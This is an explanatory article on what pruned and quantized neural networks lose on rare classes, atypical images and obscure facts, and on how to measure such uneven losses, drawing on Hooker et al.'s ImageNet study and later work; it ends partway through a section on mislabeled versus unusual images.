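# What compressed neural networks forget: losses on rare examples, classes and features

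## What do pruning and quantization do, and what does "without loss" mean?

Compressing a trained neural network makes it smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. The two most common methods are pruning, which sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero, and quantization, which stores those numbers with less precision. Both work surprisingly well. A network can often have half of its numbers pruned and still give nearly as many right answers as before. But overall accuracy is an average over the chosen test inputs, and it doesn't show which kinds of input the network now gets wrong. Since 2019, researchers have been studying whether the losses are spread evenly or concentrated on unusual photographs, small groups of people, less-used languages and obscure facts.

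### Weights, training and the test set

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, carried out by units called neurons. A photograph goes in as a list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. A language model works in much the same way, but its input is text and its scores rank the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.

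During training, a program repeatedly gives the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Common kinds of input therefore have many more chances to shape the weights than rare kinds. Developers hold back a separate collection of examples, the test set, to check how well the network handles new inputs. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network answers correctly, whatever their kind. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of this research, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on another 50,000.

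For language models, the usual average is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text across all its tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

### Why people compress networks, and how often

The simplest reason to compress a network is to save memory. A language model with 175 billion weights takes up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than any single graphics processor could hold in 2022. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reduced a model of this size to 3 bits per weight, so that it needed about 63 gigabytes and ran on one processor instead of five. It also ran about three times faster, because a model generating text spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Fetching uses energy too. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural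 Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) estimates that reading one number from main memory takes roughly 700 times as much energy as adding two numbers, which matters a good deal on a phone.

Compressed models are now widely available to consumers. Quantized language models usually reach personal computers in a file format called GGUF. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) counted over 200,000 GGUF builds on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site held 2,669,509 public model repositories in February. The GGUF builds equal about 7% of that total, and probably a smaller share of the October total, which was larger.

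Longpre and colleagues found a smaller figure for downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), tracing only 4% of Hugging Face downloads to quantized derivatives. That count leaves out other channels. On Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home, a single Llama-3.2 repository has more than 81 million downloads, and Singh and colleagues note that the default command fetches a 4-bit version. Hugging Face (2026) observed that individuals and small groups, not the original developers, make many of the quantized copies. People who run a model at home are therefore often using a version whose accuracy nobody has published.

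### Pruning

Magnitude pruning, the oldest method still in wide use, removes the weights closest to zero, on the theory that they contribute least. Han and colleagues trained a network, set every weight below a threshold magnitude to zero, and then retrained the remaining weights to compensate. They also removed any neuron left without incoming or outgoing connections. Several rounds of this cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while its error rate on ImageNet went from 42.78% to 42.77%. Without retraining, accuracy began to drop once about a third of the weights remained, but with repeated pruning and retraining, it didn't drop until about a tenth remained.

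One-shot pruning removes all the condemned weights at once. Gradual pruning spreads the removal over training. In the version of Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, the sparsity (the fraction of weights set to zero) follows a curve that rises fast and then flattens:

s(t) = S · [1 − (1 − t)³]

Here S is the final sparsity and t runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning period, starting from an unpruned network. If the target is 90%, the network has lost 52% of its weights a quarter of the way through and 79% halfway through. Every few hundred training steps, the program sorts the weights in each layer again and zeroes the smallest, and training continues in between. An ImageNet classifier pruned this way scored 78.0% at 50% sparsity and 74.6% at 87.5% sparsity, compared with 78.1% for the intact model.

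Retraining a model with hundreds of billions of weights is too expensive for most people, and without retraining, the magnitude rule works poorly on such models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that the performance of a 175-billion-weight language model collapsed when magnitude pruning went beyond 30% sparsity. A likely reason is that some inputs to a neuron in a large language model are about 100 times larger than the typical one, so a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small input.

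Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, takes this into account. It scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input:

score = |w| × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …)

The x's are the input's values on a small sample of text, called the calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 2, and a weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 100. Their scores are 1 and 10, so Wanda removes the 0.5 weight, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight. Wanda compares each weight only with others feeding the same neuron, then removes the lowest-scoring share and leaves the rest unchanged.

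The formula can give low scores to weights whose inputs are rarely active. An input that stays at zero throughout the calibration text has norm zero, so all its weights score zero, however large they are. An input that reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 and is zero otherwise has the same norm as one that is 0.1 on every token.

SparseGPT, by contrast, changes the weights it keeps. One layer at a time, it looks for a sparse set of weights that keeps the layer's output on the calibration data as close as possible to the original. If two inputs to a neuron nearly always have the same value, for example, it can delete a weight of 0.3 on one and add about 0.3 to the weight on the other, and the output hardly changes. It estimates the damage from deleting a weight w as w²/h, where h is large if other inputs can compensate for the lost one, and deletes the weights with the lowest estimates. Because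 these adjustments rely on the calibration data, the output will be wrong if an unusual input makes the two values differ.

Sun and colleagues compared the three rules on the LLaMA language models at 50% sparsity, without retraining. The figures are average percentage accuracies over seven question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 65 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
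| Intact model | 59.99 | 66.97 |
| Magnitude pruning | 46.94 | 62.74 |
| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 66.30 |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 66.67 |

The larger model loses almost nothing on this average when pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda, but more than four points with magnitude pruning. The smaller model loses at least five points with every method.

All of this is unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. The zeros it leaves are scattered, so ordinary chips gain little speed from them. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, neurons or layers, which leaves a smaller network. It is also much coarser. Frantar and Alistarh note that a standard image classifier can lose 90% of its weights individually without trouble, while removing even half of it in whole columns is hard. The coarsest form is layer removal, which passes one layer's output past the next layer to the one after. A compromise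 called 2:4 sparsity zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some NVIDIA chips can exploit. Under that constraint, the smaller LLaMA model pruned with Wanda scored 48.53%, nearly six points below the unconstrained version.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it. With b bits a computer can distinguish 2ᵇ values, so 4 bits allow 16 and 2 bits allow 4. Round-to-nearest quantization, the simplest method, takes a row of weights, finds the smallest (m) and the largest (M), and lays an evenly spaced grid between them:

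step Δ = (M − m) / (2ᵇ − 1)

rounded weight = m + Δ · round((w − m) / Δ)

If a row of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the step at 4 bits is 1.5/15 = 0.1. A weight of 0.43 lies 12.3 steps above the bottom of the grid, which rounds to 12, so the stored value is −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 and the error is 0.03. At 2 bits the step is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the same weight is stored as 0.2, an error of 0.23. A weight of 0.04 becomes exactly zero at 4 bits, so coarse rounding also prunes some weights.

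GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, corrects for rounding errors much as SparseGPT corrects for deleted weights. It goes through a layer column by column. When it rounds a weight, say from 0.43 to 0.4, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel as much of the resulting error on the calibration data as it can. Those data were 128 segments of web text, about 262,000 tokens. On a test text from Wikipedia, the intact 175-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 8.34. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised it to 10.54, and GPTQ raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, perplexity was above 7,000 with plain rounding and 8.68 with GPTQ.

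On personal computers, most GGUF builds use more bits for the parts of the model that rounding harms most and fewer for the rest. Q2_K, the most compressed of the common settings, averages about 2.6 bits per weight.

### Three meanings of "rare"

Much of the confusion about what compression destroys comes from the word "rare", which researchers use for at least three different things.

A rare class is a category with few training examples. If a wildlife classifier was trained on 50,000 photographs of deer and 40 of lynx, lynx is a rare class, and even a typical photograph of a lynx belongs to it.

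An atypical example is an input unlike most others in its class, even if the class is common, such as a cartoon deer or a deer behind a fence at night. ImageNet's classes are all fairly similar in size, so uneven damage there must come largely from something other than class rarity. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) wrote in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that compression hurts the "long-tail", by which they mostly meant unusual images.

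Groups and facts can also be rare in training data. A rare group need not be a class. For example, a classifier that sorts portraits by hair colour has no class for age, but its training data may include few old people with red hair. For language models, the rare item is usually a word or a fact, and studies measure rarity in different ways. Singh and colleagues picked 429 words that are infrequent in general English, whereas Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, counted how often an answer occurs in a large public training corpus. Other studies use the Wikipedia page views of the person or place in the question. A fact can be rare by one of these measures but not another, for example when a famous country has an obscure capital.

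### What an average can hide

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 20 of them belong to one class. Before compression, the network gets 16 of those 20 right (80%). Afterwards it gets 6 right (30%), which makes it too unreliable for anyone who depends on that class. But if nothing else changes, the ten extra mistakes lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Each group moves the average by its own change in accuracy times its share of the test set, which here is 50 points × 0.002, or 0.1 points. If the compressed network also gets ten more of the other 9,980 images right, that gain cancels the loss and aggregate accuracy does not change.

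Published accuracy figures could hide large losses on a few classes. The 0.1 points that Zhu and Gupta's classifier lost at 50% sparsity amount to about 50 photographs out of 50,000. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so two classes falling from 80% to 30% would account for the whole loss. AlexNet's improvement of 0.01 points is a net gain of about five photographs, which doesn't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

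Average accuracy would not reveal whether the losses are concentrated, but this does not prove that they are. When Hooker and colleagues pruned half the weights, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.68% to 75.87%, and accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than that overall change. About 50 classes would pass such a test by chance, well below the 170 they found.

Perplexity also changes little when a model gets much worse at predicting a rare word. For example, a word might make up one token in 10,000, and a compressed model might give it a tenth of its former probability wherever it occurs. If nothing else changes, a perplexity of 8.34 rises to about 8.342, far less than the increase with GPTQ's 4-bit version.

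A claim of "no loss" therefore always refers to a particular sample of inputs and a particular score. For AlexNet, it meant error rates on the ImageNet test photographs, and for the large LLaMA model pruned with Wanda, it meant an average over seven tasks. Frantar and colleagues claimed "little-to-no accuracy loss" for GPTQ only on standard measures such as perplexity, and called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, particularly bias.

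## How is uneven loss measured?

To test whether compression hurts some inputs more than others, researchers split the test set into groups, such as common and rare classes, and compare the original and compressed models on each group. They can express a group's loss in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change which group appears to have lost more. Rare groups also tend to be small, so some of the apparent damage may be due to which images happened to be in the test set.

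### Points lost and share kept

Let A be a group's accuracy before compression and A′ its accuracy afterwards. The two simplest measures are:

absolute loss = A − A′

retention = A′ / A

Uneven loss can be measured as absolute loss, the number of extra mistakes per hundred questions, or as retention, the share of the original accuracy that is left. The two measures can disagree about which group was hurt more. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on common items and from 20% to 14% on rare ones. Common items have the larger absolute loss, 10 points against 6, but rare items have the lower retention, 70% against 83%. A group that starts at 20% can't lose more than 20 points, however badly compression damages it, so absolute loss tends to understate the damage to groups that started with low accuracy.

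Retention has the opposite weakness, because small changes look very large when a group's accuracy starts near zero. Hooker and colleagues tested pruned classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that its creators chose because classifiers get them wrong. Pruning 90% of the weights cut accuracy from 0.89% to 0.36%, which is a relative fall of 59.8% but a difference of only about 40 photographs.

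For individual classes, Hooker and colleagues subtract the change in the model's overall accuracy, M, from the change in the class. They call the result the relative recall difference ("recall" here means accuracy on one class):

relative recall difference = (A′ − A) − (M′ − M)

If 90% of the items in the example are common, overall accuracy falls from 56% to 46.4%, or 9.6 points. Rare items lost only 6 points, so their relative recall difference is +3.6 and they seem less affected than average. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the model's overall retention from each group's retention, which puts rare items 12.9 points below the model as a whole.

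| Measure | Common items (60% → 50%) | Rare items (20% → 14%) | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 10 points | 6 points | Common |
| Relative recall difference | −0.4 points | +3.6 points | Common |
| Retention | 83% | 70% | Rare |
| Retention minus overall retention | +0.5 points | −12.9 points | Rare |

A single study can mix relative and absolute measures of loss. Hooker and colleagues define even damage as every class keeping the same ratio to overall accuracy, but their statistical test compares changes in percentage points. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by 4.1 points, from 76.68% to 72.60%. A class that started at 30% accuracy and also fell by 4.1 points would count as average in the test, even though it lost 14% of its starting accuracy and the network lost only 5%.

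### Excessive loss

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes. A network can become much less sure of a right answer without any effect on its accuracy. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, use a finer measure, the excessive loss of a group:

R = J′ − J

J is the group's average loss, meaning the error that training tries to reduce. For a classifier, the loss on one image is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, if pruning lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 but the answer is still right. If pruning lowers p from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04 but the answer becomes wrong.

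Tran and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest difference in excessive loss between any two groups. With many small groups, noise alone will increase this difference. Their theory is about loss, but they report accuracy in their experiments, so the experiments support the theory only indirectly.

### Chance and lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right. If its accuracy falls from 40% to 34%, raw retention is 85%, but most of what it retained was never knowledge. Wang and Bagci subtract the chance level κ first:

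chance-corrected retention = (A′ − κ) / (A − κ)

With κ at 25%, the model had 15 points above chance and now has 9, so it kept 60%.

Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. One of the reversals comes from a study of longer inputs, not compression. The model lost 34.2 points on mathematics problems with written answers and 20.3 points on multiple-choice exam questions, so mathematics looked more fragile. After correction, the losses were 48% of the model's ability on mathematics and 70% on the exam questions.

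Scoring that requires an exact answer format can also count formatting errors as lost knowledge. Wang and Bagci asked damaged models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke this format, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer.

Chance correction becomes unstable when the intact model is barely above chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Wang and Bagci use a four-option test only if the intact model scores at least 55%, so they would not use it for the model in the example, which scores 40%.

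Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, score chest X-ray classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that have a label above images that don't. A random ranking scores roughly the label's share of the test set, which in their data is 38% for "No Finding", the most common label, and 0.26% for the rarest. The score for "No Finding" can therefore hardly fall below 38%, while the score for the rarest label can fall almost to zero. They report relative changes in this score, which probably makes the most common labels look less affected by pruning than they are.

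A model can also guess correctly on open-ended questions. If asked for the profession of an obscure person, it can answer "politician" and will sometimes be right. Suppose that 10 of the 20 points on rare items in the first example come from such guesses, and that compression doesn't change them. Then the points from real knowledge fell from 10 to 4, and retention is 40%, not 70%.

Correct guesses can also make compression seem less harmful to rare items than to common ones. If accuracy on rare items falls from 20% to 18%, they keep 90% of their original accuracy, compared with 83% for common items. Subtracting 10 percentage points for correct guesses from each group's accuracy, both before and after compression, shows that both groups keep 80%.

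One remedy is to take only the items that the intact model answered correctly and count how many the compressed model still gets right. Wang and Bagci do this, and they attribute part of the dispute over rare facts to a comparison that didn't restrict the items this way. The choice of denominator also matters. Wu and colleagues' formula for the "knowledge-loss rate" divides the number of lost answers by all the questions in a group. But they report rates as high as 99% for a set of models that includes one with an intact accuracy of 26%, so those rates must be shares of the questions answered correctly before compression. In the first example, if the compressed model gained no new right answers, the loss on rare items is 6% of all questions in that group but 30% of those the intact model got right.

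Selecting known items has its own bias, because some of them are lucky guesses. If a model tosses a coin between two answers on 20 rare questions and gets 10 right, it will get only about 5 of those 10 right when it tosses again. Half its knowledge will seem to have disappeared, although the model hasn't changed. The bias is larger for groups where the model guesses more, which are often the rare ones. Requiring more than one right answer helps. In their test on capital cities, Wang and Bagci kept a country only if the intact model had answered every question about it correctly.

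### How few examples are too few

The rarest label in Khalid and colleagues' test set, calcification of the aorta, has 55 images out of 21,081. If a model's accuracy on a group is p and the group has n images, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 55 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 37% to 63%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,500 images.

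Studies that look for the worst-hit group among many small ones are especially prone to sampling error. When Wu and colleagues removed 10% of the layers of an 8-billion-weight model, its measured preference for stereotyped answers rose by 37.5 points on questions about Down's syndrome. The 95% interval ran from −17.3 to +74.4, so it is unclear whether the preference actually rose or fell.

Fortunately, both models see the same images, and a paired test takes advantage of that. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores every item on which the two models are both right or both wrong. It uses only two counts:

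b = items that the intact model got right and the compressed model got wrong

c = items that the intact model got wrong and the compressed model got right

If compression does no net harm, each of these changed items is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose a model gets 30 of 55 images right before compression and 22 afterwards, with 9 losses and 1 gain. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the drop is 14.5 points with a standard error of 9.4, which could easily be due to chance. But if losses and gains were equally likely, a split of 9 to 1 or more extreme, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that treating the models as independent typically overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. With a paired test on about 20,000 questions, they could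 detect a loss of 0.3 points.

There are still limits to what a paired test can find in a small class. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest loss that such a test will detect 80% of the time:

detectable loss ≈ 2.8 × √( d / n )

Here d is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong. If d is 10%, the detectable loss is 8.9 points with 100 items and 4.0 points with 500. With 55 images the formula gives 11.9 points, but a class in which only 10% of the results change can't lose more than 10 points. A finding of "no significant loss" on a class that small is therefore very weak evidence that compression did not harm it.

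### Repeated training and many classes

McNemar's test compares one compressed model with one intact model. If pruning happens during training, a second run from a different random start will produce a network with different mistakes, and the loss on a class may not recur. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the two sets to vary by different amounts. If a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs, the difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard error of about 1 point. With three runs each, the number Khalid and colleagues used, it would be 3.3 points.

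Testing more networks does not increase the number of test images. Testing thirty networks on the same 50 photographs of a class can show that pruning hurts accuracy on those 50, but it's less certain that pruning would cause the same loss on other photographs of the class.

Testing every class separately also produces false alarms, about 50 among ImageNet's 1,000 classes at the usual 5% threshold. Hooker and colleagues found 58 affected classes when they stored weights at 16 bits, which is hardly more than chance would produce. At 90% sparsity they found 637, which chance can't explain. The 170 they found at 50% sparsity probably include some false alarms, but the count doesn't show which classes those are.

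The Bonferroni correction, the strictest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 classes, a loss counts as a finding only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) is at most 0.005%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it will miss many real losses in small classes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as findings. Singh and colleagues applied this method to 436 comparisons in their study of rare words.

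Kübler and colleagues' test detects damage confined to one of several tasks, and it would work equally well for groups of inputs. For each task, it measures how far the split between losses and gains is from even. It then compares the largest deviation with the largest one in many rounds of simulated coin tosses. An 8-billion-weight Llama model stored at 8 bits per weight lost 0.11 points overall, which was not significant (p = 0.21), but its worst task gave p = 0.014. That result is suggestive at best, because the study tested 17 model versions.

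### Answers that change in both directions

An average can stay still while many individual answers change. For a test with N items,

change in accuracy = (c − b) / N

flip rate = (b + c) / N

If a compressed model loses 70 correct answers and gains 65 on a 1,000-item test, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but 13.5% of the results have changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" for these changes in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. In their tests of six quantization schemes on seven tasks, accuracy changed by 0–2%, while flip rates reached 13.6%. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another as flips.

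Compressing a model can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils, which Dutta and colleagues explain by the model being less sure of its wrong answers. On a set of four-option exam questions, the gap in probability between the best and second-best options averaged 0.758 when Llama 2 70B was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily. Quantizing the model to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones. A wrong answer that changes has about a one-in-three chance, or somewhat better, of becoming right.

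Two models with the same accuracy can have little overlap in the questions they answer correctly. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if both models score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20% to 60%.

But a model can have many flips without becoming less accurate. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed model twice with the same settings, and 1.3% of the results flipped because of tiny rounding differences. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. In one 8-bit version, 8.7% of the results flipped with no detectable loss of accuracy, while in another, 9.0% flipped with a clear loss. A group on which the model is often unsure will have many flips in both directions, so a high flip rate on rare items doesn't show that compression has made the model worse at them. Studies need to report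 losses and gains separately for each group, along with the flips from rerunning the uncompressed model.

### Perplexity and rare tokens

Gains and losses cancel in perplexity too. The formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p )

Perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p), where T is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If one token's probability halves and another's doubles, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues point out that symmetric noise in ln p, however large, leaves the average of ln p unchanged.

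Every occurrence of a token counts equally in the sum, so a rare token has almost no weight. In the earlier example, a one-in-10,000 word falls to a tenth of its original probability, which raises perplexity slightly. Even that small rise is cancelled if the probability of every other token increases by 0.023% of its value, for example from 0.5 to 0.500115.

Singh and colleagues found that perplexity can be a badly misleading measure of uneven loss. At about 2.6 bits per weight, two models had similar rises in perplexity, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions of rare words and the second lost 43.6%.

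Some researchers directly compare the predictions of the original and compressed models. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The rate at which the most likely next token changed nearly equalled the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05. KL divergence, which is more widely reported, was less reliable across different models and texts. In 11% of such comparisons, it gave the better score to the copy that had changed more of its choices, compared with 1% for total variation. Both measures are averages over all tokens, so a study of rare words has to calculate them separately for those words.

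## Which images do compressed classifiers get wrong?

In the founding study of this question, Hooker and colleagues found that compression mainly reduces accuracy on a minority of classes and photographs, and they argued that these photographs belong to the long tail of unusual cases. Later studies also found uneven losses, at least when pruning is heavy. It is much less certain that the affected photographs are rare, because many are ambiguous or mislabeled.

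### Thirty networks for each setting

The study used three photograph collections, ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. CelebA has portraits of celebrities, which the networks classified as blond or not blond. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each setting, gradually pruning them by magnitude until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights were gone.

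They also tried three kinds of quantization, without further training. The first stored each weight as a 16-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, and the second stored each weight as an 8-bit integer. The third, fixed-point quantization, did all the arithmetic in 8-bit integers and used 100 training images to set the ranges.

These are the ImageNet results. A class counts as shifted if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. The last column counts photographs whose most common predicted label changed, which Hooker and colleagues call pruning identified exemplars, or PIEs.

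| Setting | Accuracy (%) | Shifted classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

Some of the shifted classes did better relative to the average and others did worse. The average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the damage was more concentrated than the benefit. On CIFAR-10, no level of pruning shifted more than two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that even a heavily pruned network has enough weights for such a simple task.

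They also conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but the table doesn't support this for networks with the same overall accuracy. Fixed-point quantization and 30% pruning both left the networks with 76.46% accuracy, and quantization shifted more classes, 119 against 68. They base the conclusion on a comparison with 90% pruning, which shifted 637 classes but also lowered overall accuracy much more than quantization did.

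Pruning reduced accuracy proportionally more on corrupted photographs, and on natural ones that fool most classifiers, than on ordinary ones. For example, with 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on photographs with speckled noise fell from 42.23% to 25.29%.

### How to find a PIE

The procedure for finding PIEs has three steps:

1. Run the photograph through all 30 intact networks and note the most common answer.
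2. Do the same with the 30 networks pruned to a given sparsity.
3. If the two answers differ, the photograph is a PIE at that sparsity.

Suppose that 20 of the intact networks classify a photograph as a rock crab and 10 as a fiddler crab, while 12 of the pruned networks classify it as a rock crab and 18 as a fiddler crab. The photograph is then a PIE. The procedure doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled photographs.

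Comparing the most common answers reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs, but it's a crude measure. If all 30 intact networks classify a photograph correctly and only 16 of the 30 pruned ones do, accuracy on it has fallen from 100% to 53%, but it isn't a PIE because the most common answer is still correct. A photograph does count as a PIE if the number of correct networks falls only from 16 to 14 and the other 16 pruned networks all give the same wrong answer.

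At 90% sparsity, PIEs made up 10.27% of the test photographs in ImageNet, 2.16% in CIFAR-10 and 16.17% in CelebA. An intact network correctly classified 39.81% of the ImageNet PIEs, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set and 81.20% of a sample without PIEs.

These figures limit how much of the drop in ImageNet accuracy PIEs can account for. If the pruned networks had got every PIE wrong, they would have lost 39.81% × 10.27%, or about 4.1 points, on PIEs alone, which equals the whole drop. But they almost certainly got some PIEs right. If they got 20% right, PIEs would account for only about half of the drop. The rest would come from photographs on which the most common answer stayed the same after pruning but fewer networks gave it.

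### What people saw in the photographs

To find out what makes PIEs different, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 ImageNet photographs. The sample was balanced between PIEs and other photographs, and the volunteers didn't know which were which.

| Volunteers' judgement | PIEs (%) | Other photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05 | 8.90 |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15 | 39.53 |
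| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55 | 8.90 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76 | 3.43 |
| Corrupted image, such as blur or added text | 13.72 | 14.37 |

Most of these differences concern difficulty or ambiguity, not rarity. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a screen and a mouse has several reasonable labels, but it is not unusual. An ordinary rock crab is hard to tell from a fiddler crab, although Hooker and colleagues count fine distinctions as a sign of an atypical image. Abstract depictions are the clearest case of atypical images in the table, and they were uncommon in both groups. If half of the sample were PIEs, the percentages amount to about 35 photographs against 21, a difference near the limit of what chance could produce.

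Wrong labels can't fully explain the PIEs either, since the volunteers accepted the labels of about 80% of them. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, but PIEs might still show rare kinds of rock crab or desk. Testing that would require counting similar photographs in the training set, which can't be done from the volunteers' answers.

### Changes that happen without pruning

Storing the weights at 16 bits produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. This is suspicious because rounding to 16 bits typically changes a weight by less than 0.05% of its value, which seems unlikely to alter the most common answer on 4% of the photographs. Average accuracy also hardly changed.

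A better explanation is that each setting had its own 30 training runs, and any two sets of networks will differ. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that networks trained in the same way disagree substantially on CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, especially on those they misclassify. Comparing two sets of 30 intact networks would measure this background disagreement, but Hooker and colleagues' tables don't include this comparison. If the background is about 2,000 photographs, it could account for nearly all the PIEs at 30% and 50% sparsity. At 90%, it would leave roughly 3,100 to attribute to pruning.

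This also makes the low accuracy on PIEs less informative. Accidental changes happen mostly on photographs where the networks already disagreed, and when 30 networks disagree about a photograph, many of them get it wrong. PIEs would therefore look hard even if pruning had no effect. At 30% sparsity, the intact network got only 26.21% of the PIEs right, compared with 39.81% at 90% sparsity, probably because heavier pruning adds photographs that intact networks usually classify correctly. On CelebA, which has only two possible answers, accuracy on PIEs stayed between 49% and 53% at every sparsity from 30% to 90%, about the same as random guessing.

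In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer, an image classifier based on a language-model design, and then briefly retrained it on ImageNet to recover its accuracy. A control network received the same extra training without pruning, and its answers differed from the original network's on 10.0% of the photographs. After 70% pruning, the figure was 12.2% with Wanda and 11.5% with magnitude pruning, so most of the changes could have come from the retraining. With 90% Wanda pruning, 34.9% of the answers changed, which is more than retraining alone can explain.

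Accuracy on single classes followed the same pattern. Extra training alone changed class accuracies with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning to 70% sparsity added changes of 5.7 points. To check how much of this was noise, Zhang split each class's 50 test photographs into halves and compared the losses on the two halves. The uneven damage at high sparsity was mostly real. The losses on the two halves had a correlation of 0.70 at 90% sparsity, compared with 0.49 at 70%, and Wanda and magnitude pruning hurt largely the same classes at 90%, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

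Without retraining, the loss of accuracy can be severe at lower sparsities too. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights at once this way, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%.

### Unusual photographs and wrong labels

An unusual photograph with the right label and an ordinary photograph with the wrong label can be hard to distinguish from a network's output, because the network gives the recorded label a low probability in both cases. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to separate them, using uncompressed networks. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative, CIFAR-100, in which 20% of the images had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. In one version, the atypical images were those that appeared less often, and in another they were those least consistent with the rest of the collection.

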